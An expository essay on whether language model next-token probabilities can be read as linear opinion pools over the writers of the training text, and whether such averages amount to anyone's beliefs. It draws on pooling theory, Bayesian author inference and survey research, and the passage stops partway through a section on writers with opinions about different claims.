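# Language model probabilities as averages of many writers' opinions, and whether such averages are anyone's beliefs

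## What are credences, next-token distributions and opinion pools?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing by people who disagree about a great deal, and its probabilities can be read as an average of what those people would say. If a tenth of the writers would finish a sentence one way and nine tenths another, the model should give the two endings probabilities near 0.1 and 0.9. Statisticians and philosophers studied such averages, which they call linear opinion pools, for decades before language models existed. They have long known that a committee's average opinion may differ from the opinion of every member. So if a model's probability is an average of many people's opinions, it is unclear whether anyone holds that average opinion.

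### Degrees of belief

People believe some things more firmly than others. Philosophers measure this firmness with a number from 0 to 1, called a credence. Someone who is 75% confident of rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.75 in the proposition that it will rain tomorrow. A proposition is a claim that is true or false, however it is worded.

Credences should be coherent, which means that they obey certain rules. Hanti Lin's *Bayesian Epistemology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the usual ones. No credence is negative. The credences in a complete list of possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, sum to 1. The credence in a broader claim is the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true, so the credence in "rain" is the credence in "light rain" plus the credence in "heavy rain".

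One argument for obeying the rules of probability is that breaking them can lead to a sure loss. In an example adapted from Lin, a person has a credence of 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain, which sum to 1.05. If her credences fix the prices at which she will bet, she pays 75 dollars for a ticket worth 100 if it rains, and 30 dollars for a ticket worth 100 if it stays dry. She has spent 105 dollars and will collect 100 whatever the weather. Lin reports a weakness in this argument: a person who hates betting may be very sure of rain and still refuse a cheap ticket. Some philosophers therefore argue from accuracy instead of money. If we score each credence by its squared distance from the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), the coherent pair 0.725 and 0.275 does slightly better than 0.75 and 0.30 whether it rains or not.

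Credences also have to respond to evidence, and the standard rule for this is conditioning. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 in a dry day, 0.3 in light rain and 0.2 in heavy rain, and then learns for certain that there will be no heavy rain. She lowers her credence in heavy rain to 0 and scales up the other two by the same factor, to 0.625 and 0.375, so that her credences again sum to 1.

There is less agreement about what a credence is. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes the two main views. Mentalists take credences to be real mental states that, together with a person's desires, cause her actions. Behaviourists take them to be a formal device for describing choices. If a person's choices are orderly enough, we can describe her as if she were maximising expected benefit under some set of credences, and on this view there is nothing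 more to having them. Keeling and Street argue that scientists who speak of a language model's confidence usually mean it in the mentalist sense.

### From a context to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The list of tokens it can handle is its vocabulary. Given the text so far, called the context, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities sum to 1 and together form the next-token distribution.

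The computation runs in stages. The program replaces each token of the context with a long list of numbers, chosen so that tokens that turn up in similar surroundings get similar lists. A series of processing blocks then revises each list in the light of the others. From the output of the last block the program computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A last formula, the softmax, turns the scores $x_1, \dots, x_N$ into probabilities:

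$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{x_i/T}}$$

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only three tokens, and after "The cat sat on the" it gives "mat" a score of 3, "chair" 2 and "train" 0. The formula turns these scores into probabilities that depend on the temperature $T$, which the user controls. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. At $T = 0.5$, "mat" rises to 0.88 and "train" falls to almost nothing. A probability that a user can change in this way does not look much like an opinion. Keeling and Street reply that the temperature used during training, typically 1, is less arbitrary than the others.

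To produce text, the program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. After "Who directed Fight Club?" it may draw "David" and then "Fincher". The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn.

The program learns its probabilities in training, by predicting the next token of existing texts. An algorithm compares each prediction with the token the writer used. The usual penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the program gave to that token, so the penalty is about 0.7 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, of which there may be hundreds of billions, to lower the penalty. No one tells the program the right probability, because a text contains only the continuation its writer chose. But if "mat" follows the same context in 70 of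 100 cases, the total penalty over those cases is lowest when the program gives "mat" a probability of exactly 0.7. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, call this kind of learning distribution estimation. An ideal learner would end up with the distribution that generated the data, and if we group the data by writer, we can express each frequency as an average over writers.

### Base models and post-trained models

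A model that has had only this training is called a base model. It continues text, so if the text is a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. The assistants that most people use have also gone through post-training. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on this year's International AI Safety Report, capability gains increasingly come from post-training.

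Wagner and Abend describe post-training in two steps. Developers first train the base model on instructions paired with good responses, using the same penalty as before, but on a selection of helpful replies rather than a sample of what people write. In the second step, a separate reward model, trained on people's judgements of the model's outputs, scores whole responses, and an algorithm shifts probability towards those that score well. Because each response is scored separately, the reward alone would be highest if all the probability were on the best response, so developers add a term that penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier distribution.

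After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a base model should give "are" and "is" probabilities that roughly match how often each follows in the training text. If a user instead quotes the phrase and asks which word is most likely to follow, the best response is always "are", so a well-trained assistant should give it a probability close to 1. Wagner and Abend point out that researchers have compared the two probabilities as if they should be equal and counted the gap as a fault in the model.

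### Pooling opinions

Suppose a panel of three climate experts has to tell a government how likely it is that global temperatures will rise by more than one degree Celsius within two decades. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) give the experts the probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The panel needs one number, and the obvious proposal is to average the three, which gives 0.5.

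A pooling function is any rule that takes several people's probabilities and returns one collective set of probabilities. The simple average is one such rule. More generally, a linear pool gives each person $i$ a fixed weight $w_i$, where no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1, and sets the collective probability of an event $A$ at

$$P(A) = w_1P_1(A) + w_2P_2(A) + \dots + w_nP_n(A).$$

If the government trusts the first expert most and uses the weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the panel's figure falls to 0.42. A pool that gives one person all the weight is also linear, and Dietrich and List call that case an "expert rule" or a "dictatorship". They trace linear pooling to Stone (1961), "or even Laplace". Stone wrote about a group that must make a joint decision and whose members agree on what they want but disagree about the probabilities.

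A geometric pool multiplies where a linear pool adds. It works on possible worlds, meaning complete ways in which things could turn out, and gives each world $\omega$ the probability

$$P(\omega) = c\,P_1(\omega)^{w_1}P_2(\omega)^{w_2}\cdots P_n(\omega)^{w_n},$$

where $c$ is whatever number makes the results sum to 1. With equal weights, the climate panel's product for a rise is the cube root of $0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.7$, about 0.472. The product for no rise is also 0.472. These sum to 0.944, and rescaling brings each to 0.5, the same answer as before, but only because the three opinions lie evenly around the middle. Had the third expert said 0.99, the linear pool would give 0.60 and the geometric pool 0.78. Near-certainty pulls much harder on a product than on a sum. A zero pulls hardest of all, since one expert who gives a world no probability wipes it out for the whole panel, and Dietrich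 and List therefore define geometric pools only for people who give every world more than zero. Neither rule is simply the right one; theorems show that each preserves some things and loses others.

Dietrich and List also ask how to interpret the collective number. It may be a compromise, in which case the experts keep their own opinions and use the pooled one only when they speak or act for the panel. Or it may be a consensus, which they all adopt as their own opinion.

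### Two parts of one question

To call a next-token distribution a linear pool, one has to say whose opinions it averages. The natural candidates are the writers of the training text. Each writer's opinion would be the probabilities of the ways he or she might continue the context, weighted by the writer's share of the text. The first part of the question is whether a model's probabilities really break down this way. They may not, because people often write things they do not believe, and post-training rewards good answers whether or not they are common.

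The second part is whether an average is anybody's belief. The difficulty doesn't show in the climate panel example, because the second expert's own credence happens to equal the average, 0.5. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) begins with three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that the world will have eradicated polio by 2030. Their average is also 50%, but none of them holds that credence. There are still good reasons to compute it, and who believes it, if anyone, depends on the reason. Someone who hears all three and revises her own view to 50% now holds that credence. A company board that pools its members' opinions to act may be an agent in its own right, with the pooled credence as its own. An average can also be a useful one-line summary for a policymaker even if nobody believes it.

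### Asking a model how likely something is

Researchers estimate a language model's confidence in a claim in three ways, which Keeling and Street illustrate with the claim that Fincher directed Fight Club. They can ask the model how confident it is that the claim is true. They can ask it a hundred times who directed the film and count the answers. If 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, the estimate is 40%. Or they can write "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and read off the probability of the token "True".

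Keeling and Street doubt all three, especially the last, because it assigns probabilities to tokens, while a credence is about a proposition. In answer to "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?", the tokens "Yes", "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm the same proposition and split the probability among them. Adding their probabilities helps, but some probability also goes to "probably", which itself expresses a degree of confidence in the proposition, and there is no obvious way to combine 70% on "Yes" with 12% on "probably".

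Next-token probabilities can also differ from the probabilities of events for reasons unrelated to vocabulary. For example, a coin might land heads 60% of the time. If a model completes a sentence about a toss, its probabilities will reflect how often writers mention heads, which may not be 60%. If it has to predict the toss, the most accurate policy is to answer "heads" every time. The right answer is 0.6 only if the model is asked for the probability itself. Wagner and Abend therefore recommend asking for the probability, though they concede that the figures models state are often poorly calibrated, meaning that things given a probability of 80% do not happen 80% of the time.

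Wagner and Abend imagine a model whose answers on the shape of the Earth follow a 2022 survey of American adults, with 80% for round, 10% for flat and 10% for not sure. These figures are informative about Americans but absurd as degrees of belief about the Earth, and Wagner and Abend argue that a model with access to the scientific evidence should not copy them. A user who saw only the 10% for flat could not tell whether it was the share of Americans who hold that view or the model's own degree of belief.

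For everyday purposes, it may not matter much whether anyone believes a probability. Rain forecasts that come true as often as they should are useful even if nobody believes them, and people can check their calibration against past forecasts. But a user who asks a model whether polio will be gone by 2030 and reads "50%" has no such record. If the figure is an average, it makes sense to ask whose opinions went into it and whether they were close together or as far apart as 20% and 70%. If it is a judgement, the user can ask for the evidence behind it.

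## In what sense is a next-token distribution an average over writers?

The case for calling a model's probabilities an average over writers has two parts. First, training moves the model's probability for each token towards the frequency with which people write that token in that context. Second, any such frequency equals a weighted average over the people who might be writing. The second part is a theorem of probability and holds exactly, but the first holds only approximately, and it takes experiments to find out how good the approximation is.

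### The lowest possible penalty

As the "mat" example showed, the training penalty, $-\log p$ for each token, is lowest on average when the program's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If people continue with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, a program that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.61, compared with 0.76 at 0.9 and 0.69 at 0.5.

The same thing happens with any number of tokens. If $q_k$ is the true probability of token $k$ and $p_k$ is the program's, the average penalty splits into two parts:

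$$-\sum_k q_k\log p_k \;=\; -\sum_k q_k\log q_k \;+\; \sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

The first sum on the right depends only on how varied people's continuations are, so no program can reduce it. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the program's probabilities equal the true ones and positive otherwise. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that a base model's probabilities approach those of human writers if the training text is representative and training runs until the penalty stops falling.

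Real training does not fully meet these conditions. Most contexts longer than a sentence or two occur only once in the training text, so there is no frequency for the model to match, and a model that fitted its data perfectly would have memorised it. The "true" probability of a token has to mean something like how often it would come next if the same people kept writing. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, calls a language model a "smoothed version" of the distribution that human texts come from.

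Kang and colleagues tested the approximation on conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads and people's chats with AI systems. They compared a base model's average penalty on what people said next with its average penalty on replies drawn from the model itself. If the model's distribution matches people's, the two penalties should be about equal, and for base models they nearly were. But a model can pass this test and still be wrong. A program that always gave "yes" and "no" 0.5 each would get a penalty of 0.69 on every answer, so it would pass whatever people actually said.

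### Sorting the texts by writer

Suppose two people, A and B, each wrote 50 of the 100 texts in which a certain question comes up. A answers "yes" in 45 of hers (90%) and B in 10 of his (20%). The answer is "yes" in 55 of the 100 texts, so a perfectly trained model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55.

The general rule is the law of total probability. Each text has one writer, so the event "the next token is $t$" divides into separate cases: A is writing and the next token is $t$, B is writing and the next token is $t$, and so on. The probability of each case is the probability that this writer is at work, times the probability that he or she would continue with $t$. For a context $c$ and writers $w$, adding up the cases gives

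$$P(t\mid c)=\sum_w P(w\mid c)\;P(t\mid c,w).$$

This is a linear pool because the weights $P(w\mid c)$ are never negative, sum to 1, and multiply the individual writers' probabilities. The weights express a reader's uncertainty about who wrote an unsigned text, an uncertainty that A herself does not have.

The formula is true of every probability distribution over texts, so no experiment could refute it, and it doesn't explain how a network works. It implies that a model's probabilities match the average over the writers if and only if they match the frequencies in human writing. The formula also averages writing habits, so the 0.9 is how often A writes "yes", which may differ from how sure she is.

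### The weights follow Bayes' rule

Before there is any context, the weight of a writer is simply that writer's share of the texts, $P(w)$. Once there is a context, Bayes' rule gives the new weight:

$$P(w\mid c)=\frac{P(w)\,P(c\mid w)}{\sum_v P(v)\,P(c\mid v)}.$$

A writer's weight increases when he or she is more likely than the others to have written the words so far. Suppose that A and B each wrote 500 texts, and that a certain phrase occurs in 20 of A's and 5 of B's. A wrote 20 of the 25 texts that contain the phrase, so after it the weights are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. If both writers would still answer the question as they did before, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.55 to $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.2=0.76$.

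A second phrase that A uses four times as often, independently of the first, raises the odds to 16 to 1 and the average to 0.86. With more evidence of the same kind, the average approaches A's own 0.9. A context that identifies the writer therefore puts all the pool's weight on one person, which Dietrich and List call a dictatorship.

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) prove a result of this kind for artificial texts. In their model, each document is generated from a hidden "concept", such as the usual pattern of a short biography, which goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", a good predictor continues with "Polish". As the examples accumulate, the weight of every wrong concept goes to zero, provided the right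 concept differs enough from the others to outweigh the oddity of the prompt. The prompt is odd because biographies don't normally jump from one person to the next.

So the pool is linear for any given context, but its weights shift with every token, whereas the climate panel's weights were fixed in advance. The shift matters once a model writes more than one token. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) compares a linear pool to a random dictatorship, in which a lottery picks one member and only that member's opinion counts. For a single token, drawing from the average gives the same probabilities as picking a writer by lottery and drawing from that writer's distribution. For a whole text, the lottery must happen only once, at the start. A new lottery before every token, with the weights unchanged, would mix A's sentences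 with B's.

### Andreas's encyclopedia

To test whether a network would distinguish between imaginary authors with different beliefs, Andreas built a small world of propositions such as "cats are mammals" and "elephants are not small". A-type authors believe one set of propositions and B-type authors believe another. O-type authors believe both sets, even where the sets contradict each other. The three types contribute equally to an encyclopedia. Each article has one author, who writes down a random selection of the propositions they believe.

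Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a language model on them. The model was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time, and its internal state had 512 numbers. Nothing in the articles indicated who wrote them.

He then had the network write articles. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author. If the two sets are the same size and don't overlap, each supplies half of the encyclopedia's propositions. A program that drew every proposition from that overall average would write an article of ten A-propositions about once in a thousand attempts, and nearly all its articles would look like the work of O-type authors. To get near a third for each type, the network had to adjust its probabilities to what it had already written, much as Bayes'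 rule requires.

Andreas also looked for the author's type in the network's internal state. He trained a simple linear classifier on the state at the fifth token of each article, and it recovered the type in 98% of new articles. That is about as well as an ideal reasoner could do. If each token is one proposition, an O-type author has a 1 in 16 chance of drawing the first five all from the same set. The reasoner would then mistake that author for an A or a B, which limits its expected accuracy to 97.9%.

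Finally, Andreas in effect set the weights on the types of writer by hand. He started the network from its average internal state on A-type articles, and 89% of what it then generated was A-type and the rest O-type. He had not trained the network to respond to this kind of intervention.

Andreas denies that the network as a whole believes anything, because the articles contradict one another. He also acknowledges that real text differs from this world, since people write for a purpose and do not list facts at random. GPT-3 continued the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died" by saying that she always used to make it when the narrator was a child. An average of coherent writers would rarely produce such a contradiction if the weight on each writer were updated properly.

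### Author inference in larger models

Two later studies compared networks with Bayes' rule directly. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained one on sequences from an artificial process that moves between three hidden states. An ideal observer keeps a probability for each state and updates all three after every token. The researchers calculated these probabilities and looked for them inside the network. A linear map from 64 of the network's internal numbers recovered them closely, including the fractal pattern they form when plotted. The pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled which probabilities belonged to which sequence. The hidden states are not writers, and the process switches between them mid-text, but the same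 calculation is used to weight possible writers.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, worked with real language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, all of them post-trained. They filled the context with up to 128 answered questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", with answers that fitted some personality, for example a psychopathic one. Then they measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in character. To describe the results they used the log-odds of the personality, the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of its absence:

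$$\log\text{-odds} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m.$$

Here $b$ is the weight of the personality before any examples, $N$ is the number of examples, and $m$ is the strength of a direct adjustment to the network's internal state, similar to the one Andreas made. The researchers fitted the other quantities to the data, and the formula predicted behaviour on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98.

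Under Bayes' rule, every equally informative example should add the same amount to the log-odds, as each phrase did for A. In these models, each further example moved the log-odds in the direction Bayes' rule requires, but by less than the one before. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, it would take four times as many examples to double the evidence. Adjusting the models' internal state shifted the log-odds by about the same amount whatever the context, so Bigelow and colleagues treat the adjustment as a change in the initial weight.

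Judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text is a coarser task than identifying its writer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions on this task, using German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. He also gave the models a base rate, the proportion of AI texts to expect. Changing the base rate should shift the log-odds of the answer by exactly the change in the prior log-odds, but in the base models the shift was smaller. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states could separate the human texts from the AI texts, while the models' own answers mostly failed to. Information about a writer can therefore be present in a network without affecting its answer as expected.

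More recent work tests whether models can identify individual writers. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time and asked who had written it, without web access or a list of candidates. The texts included 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for a machine learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names were ever public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews.

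The topic of a text explains some of this success but not all. For 34 recent research papers, another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, named an author in 12% of cases from keywords alone, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. Fable 5.2 identified the author of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, as one would expect if evidence accumulates with each sentence. How much of a person's writing a model had probably seen mattered most. Fable 5.2 identified none of the reviewers whose names it rated as unknown to it and 76% of those it rated as very familiar.

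Desai and colleagues also found signs that models have learned something like $P(t\mid c,w)$ for particular people. Given only a Reddit username and the name of a forum, Opus 5.5 wrote comments in that user's style. When the researchers showed it these comments, it identified the intended user for 74 of the 166 accounts that it rated as familiar and had already recognised from real comments. It identified none of the 149 users whose accounts it had neither rated as familiar nor recognised. The test is lenient, because the same model wrote and judged the imitations.

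The researchers asked these models, all of them post-trained, for a name, which is different from measuring how much weight a writer has when a model predicts the next word of a review. Still, the results make it plausible that the weights can be very fine-grained for people who have published a lot online, while for everyone else a model has to rely on broader types.

### Other ways to divide the same distribution

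A single writer, C, who answers "yes" 55% of the time would also produce a probability of 0.55, as would a hundred writers whose habits average out to 0.55. Some of these cases give different probabilities for longer texts. Suppose a text contains two such questions, and each writer answers them independently. If A and B each wrote half the texts, the probability of two yeses is $0.5\times0.9^2+0.5\times0.2^2=0.425$. If C wrote them all, it is $0.55^2=0.3025$.

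The difference arises because the first answer is evidence about the writer. After one "yes", A's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.82, and the probability of a second "yes" rises to 0.77. With C, the first answer gives no such evidence, so the probability stays at 0.55. A model that predicts long texts well must treat the two cases differently, even though its next-token distribution is the same in both. Shai and colleagues found this behavior in a transformer trained on sequences in which two random digits determine a third, so that many contexts call for the same next-token probabilities but different expectations about what follows. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between the ideal observer's probabilities for the hidden states, with a fit of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. They matched distances between the next-token predictions much less well, with a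 fit of 0.31.

Different populations of writers can give the same probabilities for pairs of answers. If 60% of texts came from someone who says "yes" 83.6% of the time and 40% from someone who says it 12.1% of the time, the probability of one "yes" would again be 0.55 and the probability of two would again be 0.425. The populations first differ in the probability of three yeses, which is 0.351 here and 0.369 for A and B.

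Even unlimited text would not show how many people wrote it. A crowd in which half the members answer like A and half like B gives the same probabilities as A and B alone. So does one person who writes each text entirely in A's frame of mind or entirely in B's, equally often. For this reason Kang and colleagues average over "author states", which include emotions and goals, rather than over persons. The theorem holds for any labels that sort the texts, so one could also average over websites or over the months in which people wrote. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, describes a language model as a mixture with one writing style per author or one per demographic group.

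Dividing the texts by writer is usually more useful than dividing them by month. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Because they persist, a network that infers them from the early part of a text can better predict the rest, so training favours networks that do this. The month of writing is rarely as informative. But a division can be more useful without being the only correct one. Each way of dividing the texts gives a different list of names and weights for the opinions that went into a figure of 55%, and all the lists can be correct.

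### Adding scores and averaging probabilities

The steps inside a network look quite unlike an average over writers. Each processing block adds its contribution to a running list of numbers, and the scores come from the final list. Because the softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score, and $e^{x+y}=e^x e^y$, adding scores amounts to multiplying probabilities. Lee and colleagues point out that any way of splitting the scores into a sum corresponds exactly to a logarithmic pool, also called a geometric pool.

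Suppose one part of a network would by itself give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and another would give it 0.2. The score for "yes" is then 2.20 above the score for "no" in the first part and 1.39 below it in the second. Averaging the scores puts "yes" ahead by 0.41, which the softmax turns into a probability of 0.60, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.55. If the first part has a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, the results are 0.81 and 0.76. The gap widens when one part is nearly certain, as it did for the climate panel.

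A language model's output can be a geometric pool of network parts without being a geometric pool of its writers' opinions. Lee and colleagues add up parts of a network, and nothing ties each part to a writer. The softmax also allows a network to produce the linear average of the writers' opinions. To give "yes" a probability of 0.55, the score for "yes" only has to be 0.20 higher than the score for "no", and the earlier blocks can compute whatever scores are needed to match the training text.

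Some networks average probabilities in their last step. *Mixture of Decoders for Diverse Dialog Response Generation* (2026) describes one such design, the mixture of softmaxes, which computes several complete distributions over the vocabulary and averages them with weights that depend on the context. These distributions need not correspond to writers, because training sets both them and the weights to whatever values predict the text best.

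For ordinary networks, the formula for the average is best read as describing the output, not necessarily how the network computes it. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) uses a formula of the same form, with hidden concepts in place of writers, and cautions that a language model might not arrive at the sum by taking a weighted average. Bigelow and colleagues likewise leave open how networks perform the updating in their equation. The classifier in Andreas's experiment and the fractal pattern that Shai and colleagues recovered are evidence that networks hold something like the weights in their internal states. Neither result shows that a network then multiplies each weight by a writer's probability and adds up the products.

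## Is the average taken over what writers believe or over what they write?

The average is taken over how often each writer gives an answer, and her confidence in that answer does not appear in the formula. A writer who answers "yes" in 90% of her texts may be 90% sure, or she may be entirely sure and sometimes joking, or she may work for a newspaper whose editor insists on "yes". The average of what a group of writers believes can therefore differ from the average of what they write, and a base model learns only from the writing.

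Take some claim, and let $b_w$ be writer $w$'s credence in it. Let $h_w$ be the probability that the same writer, on coming to the question whether the claim is true, writes "yes". With the weights $P(w\mid c)$ as before, the two averages are

$$\text{average writing}=\sum_w P(w\mid c)\,h_w,\qquad \text{average credence}=\sum_w P(w\mid c)\,b_w.$$

A well-trained base model's probability for "yes" approximates the average on the left. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) evaluates models by $-\log p$, the same quantity used as the training penalty, and cautions that it measures the probability of tokens in a context "and nothing more". The paper adds that whether this probability amounts to belief is a contentious question in philosophy.

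### Three groups of writers

Suppose that 100 writers each answer the question once and have equal weight. Writers who are unsure give whichever answer they think likelier.

| Group | Credences | What they write | Average writing | Average credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two camps | 70 writers at 1, 30 at 0 | 70 "yes", 30 "no" | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2. Everyone fairly sure | 100 writers at 0.7 | 100 "yes" | 1.00 | 0.70 |
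| 3. A lukewarm majority | 60 writers at 0.55, 40 at 0.05 | 60 "yes", 40 "no" | 0.60 | 0.35 |

In the two camps, the average of what writers believe and the average of what they write are both 0.7, although nobody's credence is 0.7. When everyone is fairly sure, every writer's credence is 0.7, so the average credence is also one that people hold. But they would all write "yes" despite their doubts, so a model that learned from them would give "yes" a probability of 1. With the lukewarm majority, the model would favour "yes" while the average credence is well below one half, because the 60 who write "yes" barely believe it and the other 40 are nearly certain that it is false.

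### When the two averages agree

Subtracting one average from the other leaves $\sum_w P(w\mid c)(h_w-b_w)$. This is zero for every possible mix of writers only if $h_w=b_w$ for every writer, so that each answers in proportion to their credence. Somebody who is 70% sure would write "yes" in seven texts out of ten and "no" in the other three. The two camps meet the condition because people who are certain always give the same answer. In other groups the differences may happen to cancel, as with 50 writers at 0.7 and 50 at 0.3, where both averages are 0.5.

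People who want to be right have no reason to vary their answers in proportion to their confidence. If each of many claims has a 70% chance of being true, someone who answers "yes" to a random 70% of them and "no" to the rest is right only $0.7^2+0.3^2$, or 58%, of the time, while someone who always answers "yes" is right 70% of the time. Most people settle on an answer and repeat it, and someone who wrote "yes" on Monday and "no" on Tuesday, with no new evidence in between, would be expected to explain the change.

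The answer people settle on depends partly on how the question is worded. Juster (1966), in *The Logic of a Probability Survey*, studied surveys of households' buying plans and supposed that people say "yes" when the probability is above some threshold. His example was a family holiday he had not planned but thought very likely. If an interviewer asked whether he "expected" to take it, he would probably say yes. He would probably say he didn't know if the word was "intend", and no if it was "plan". If asked for the chances, he might say nine out of ten.

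A yes-or-no survey also misses every change below the threshold. Juster thought this was a serious problem because households that reported no plans to buy did most of the buying. In the lukewarm majority example, the 40 doubters could move from 0.05 to 0.45 without changing what they write. The average credence would rise from 0.35 to 0.51, but the model's probability would stay at 0.60.

Manski (1989), in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, worked out the most such answers can reveal. If everyone gives the more likely answer, the probabilities lie between 0.5 and 1 for people who say "yes" and between 0 and 0.5 for those who say "no". So if a share $s$ of the group says "yes", the average probability lies between $s/2$ and $s/2+1/2$. For the lukewarm majority ($s=0.6$), the average could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. In Manski's own example, everyone has a probability of 0.51,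 so everyone says "yes".

Manski tested his bounds on a 1973 survey that asked young Americans what they expected to be doing a year later. Of the men, 43% expected to take academic courses, so the bounds put the true share between 22% and 72%, and 33% took them. But 17% expected to take vocational courses and only 5% did, which is below the lower bound of 9%. The bounds assume that people know their own chances, so either these men misjudged them or they said "yes" to something they thought unlikely. The rule that people write the more likely answer is therefore an approximation too.

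A group's answers can look as if each member answered in proportion to credence when none of them did. *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* discusses an experiment by Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), who asked people to predict things like how long a cake takes to bake. The predictions closely followed the real statistics, but they were averages over many people, and the paper conjectures that the averaging accounts for most of their accuracy. Writers who are certain but disagree can create the same appearance. If 70 writers answer "yes" and 30 answer "no", a reader can't tell whether they were all certain or whether each was 70% sure and answered "yes" with that probability.

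### Text that does not state its writer's view

The writers considered so far all tried to answer truthfully, but a lot of text isn't written that way. Someone who reads "The moon is made of" may well expect "cheese" next, because of an old joke that hardly anyone who repeats it believes. When the context makes clear that a text is a story, the weights shift towards storytellers, and the model's probabilities are a fair average of what happens in stories. A bare sentence gives no such clue, so the average includes jokes as well as geology textbooks.

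Lies raise the probability a language model gives to what liars want readers to believe. Suppose 100 people advertise their used cars as accident-free, and 20 of them know their cars have been in accidents. All 100 write the phrase, so its average is 1.0, but the sellers' average credence in their own advertisements is at most 0.8. Context doesn't help much in telling the two groups apart, since a good lie looks like an honest advertisement.

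Hedged wording has the opposite fault: it expresses the writer's uncertainty, but not as a number. If all 100 of the writers who are fairly sure wrote "probably", that would describe their opinion better than "yes" does, but the probability of "yes" would be zero. To recover their average credence, someone would have to decide what probability "probably" stands for, and such words have no fixed scale. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists the average probability that goes with each phrase in a language model's answers to science questions, and "almost certain" averages 0.68, below "I think" at 0.71. Human writers may use these phrases more consistently than that model does, but different people still need not mean the same thing by the same phrase.

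Copying makes one person's opinion count many times. Suppose a reporter writes that a claim is true and 39 websites paste the report, while 60 other writers each investigate and conclude that the claim is false. The model's probability for "true" is 0.4, though only one of the 61 people who formed a view thinks so. The people who run the websites may have no opinion. Quotation also produces text that states views its writer may not hold, as when a historian writes out a flat-earther's arguments in order to discuss them.

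### Who writes, and how much

Even if everybody wrote exactly what they believed, the writing would not represent everybody equally. The weights in the formula are shares of text, so a person who writes ten times as much as another gets ten times the weight, and a person who never writes gets none.

If 100 people in a town of 1,000 are sure that a claim is true and the other 900 are sure that it is false, the average credence in the town is 0.1. But suppose the believers care about the subject and write nine texts each, while the others write one each. There are then 900 texts on each side, and a model trained on them would answer "yes" with probability 0.5. If 600 of the others had written nothing, that probability would be 0.75, even though everyone's beliefs would be the same.

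In this example the average of what is written still equals the average credence of the writers, as long as both averages use the same weights. But 0.75 describes only the people who wrote, in proportion to how much they wrote, while a survey of the town would give 0.1. Calling such an average "what people think" can therefore be wrong for two reasons: people may not write what they think, and the people who write may not be the people in question.

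Writers also select what to mention. Someone who mentions a kitchen floor probably does so because it is wet or dirty, or because somebody is lying on it. Floors described in writing must therefore be wet far more often than floors in general, even if every writer tells the truth and believes that most floors are dry.

### Writers with opinions on different claims

Theorists of pooling usually assume that every member of a panel has a credence in each of the same propositions. Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, points out that this is seldom true outside a questionnaire. One climate scientist may publish only a probability that the sea will rise by at least 60 cm by 2100, while another publishes separate probabilities for rises of 60 to 80 cm, 80 to 100 cm and more than 100 cm.

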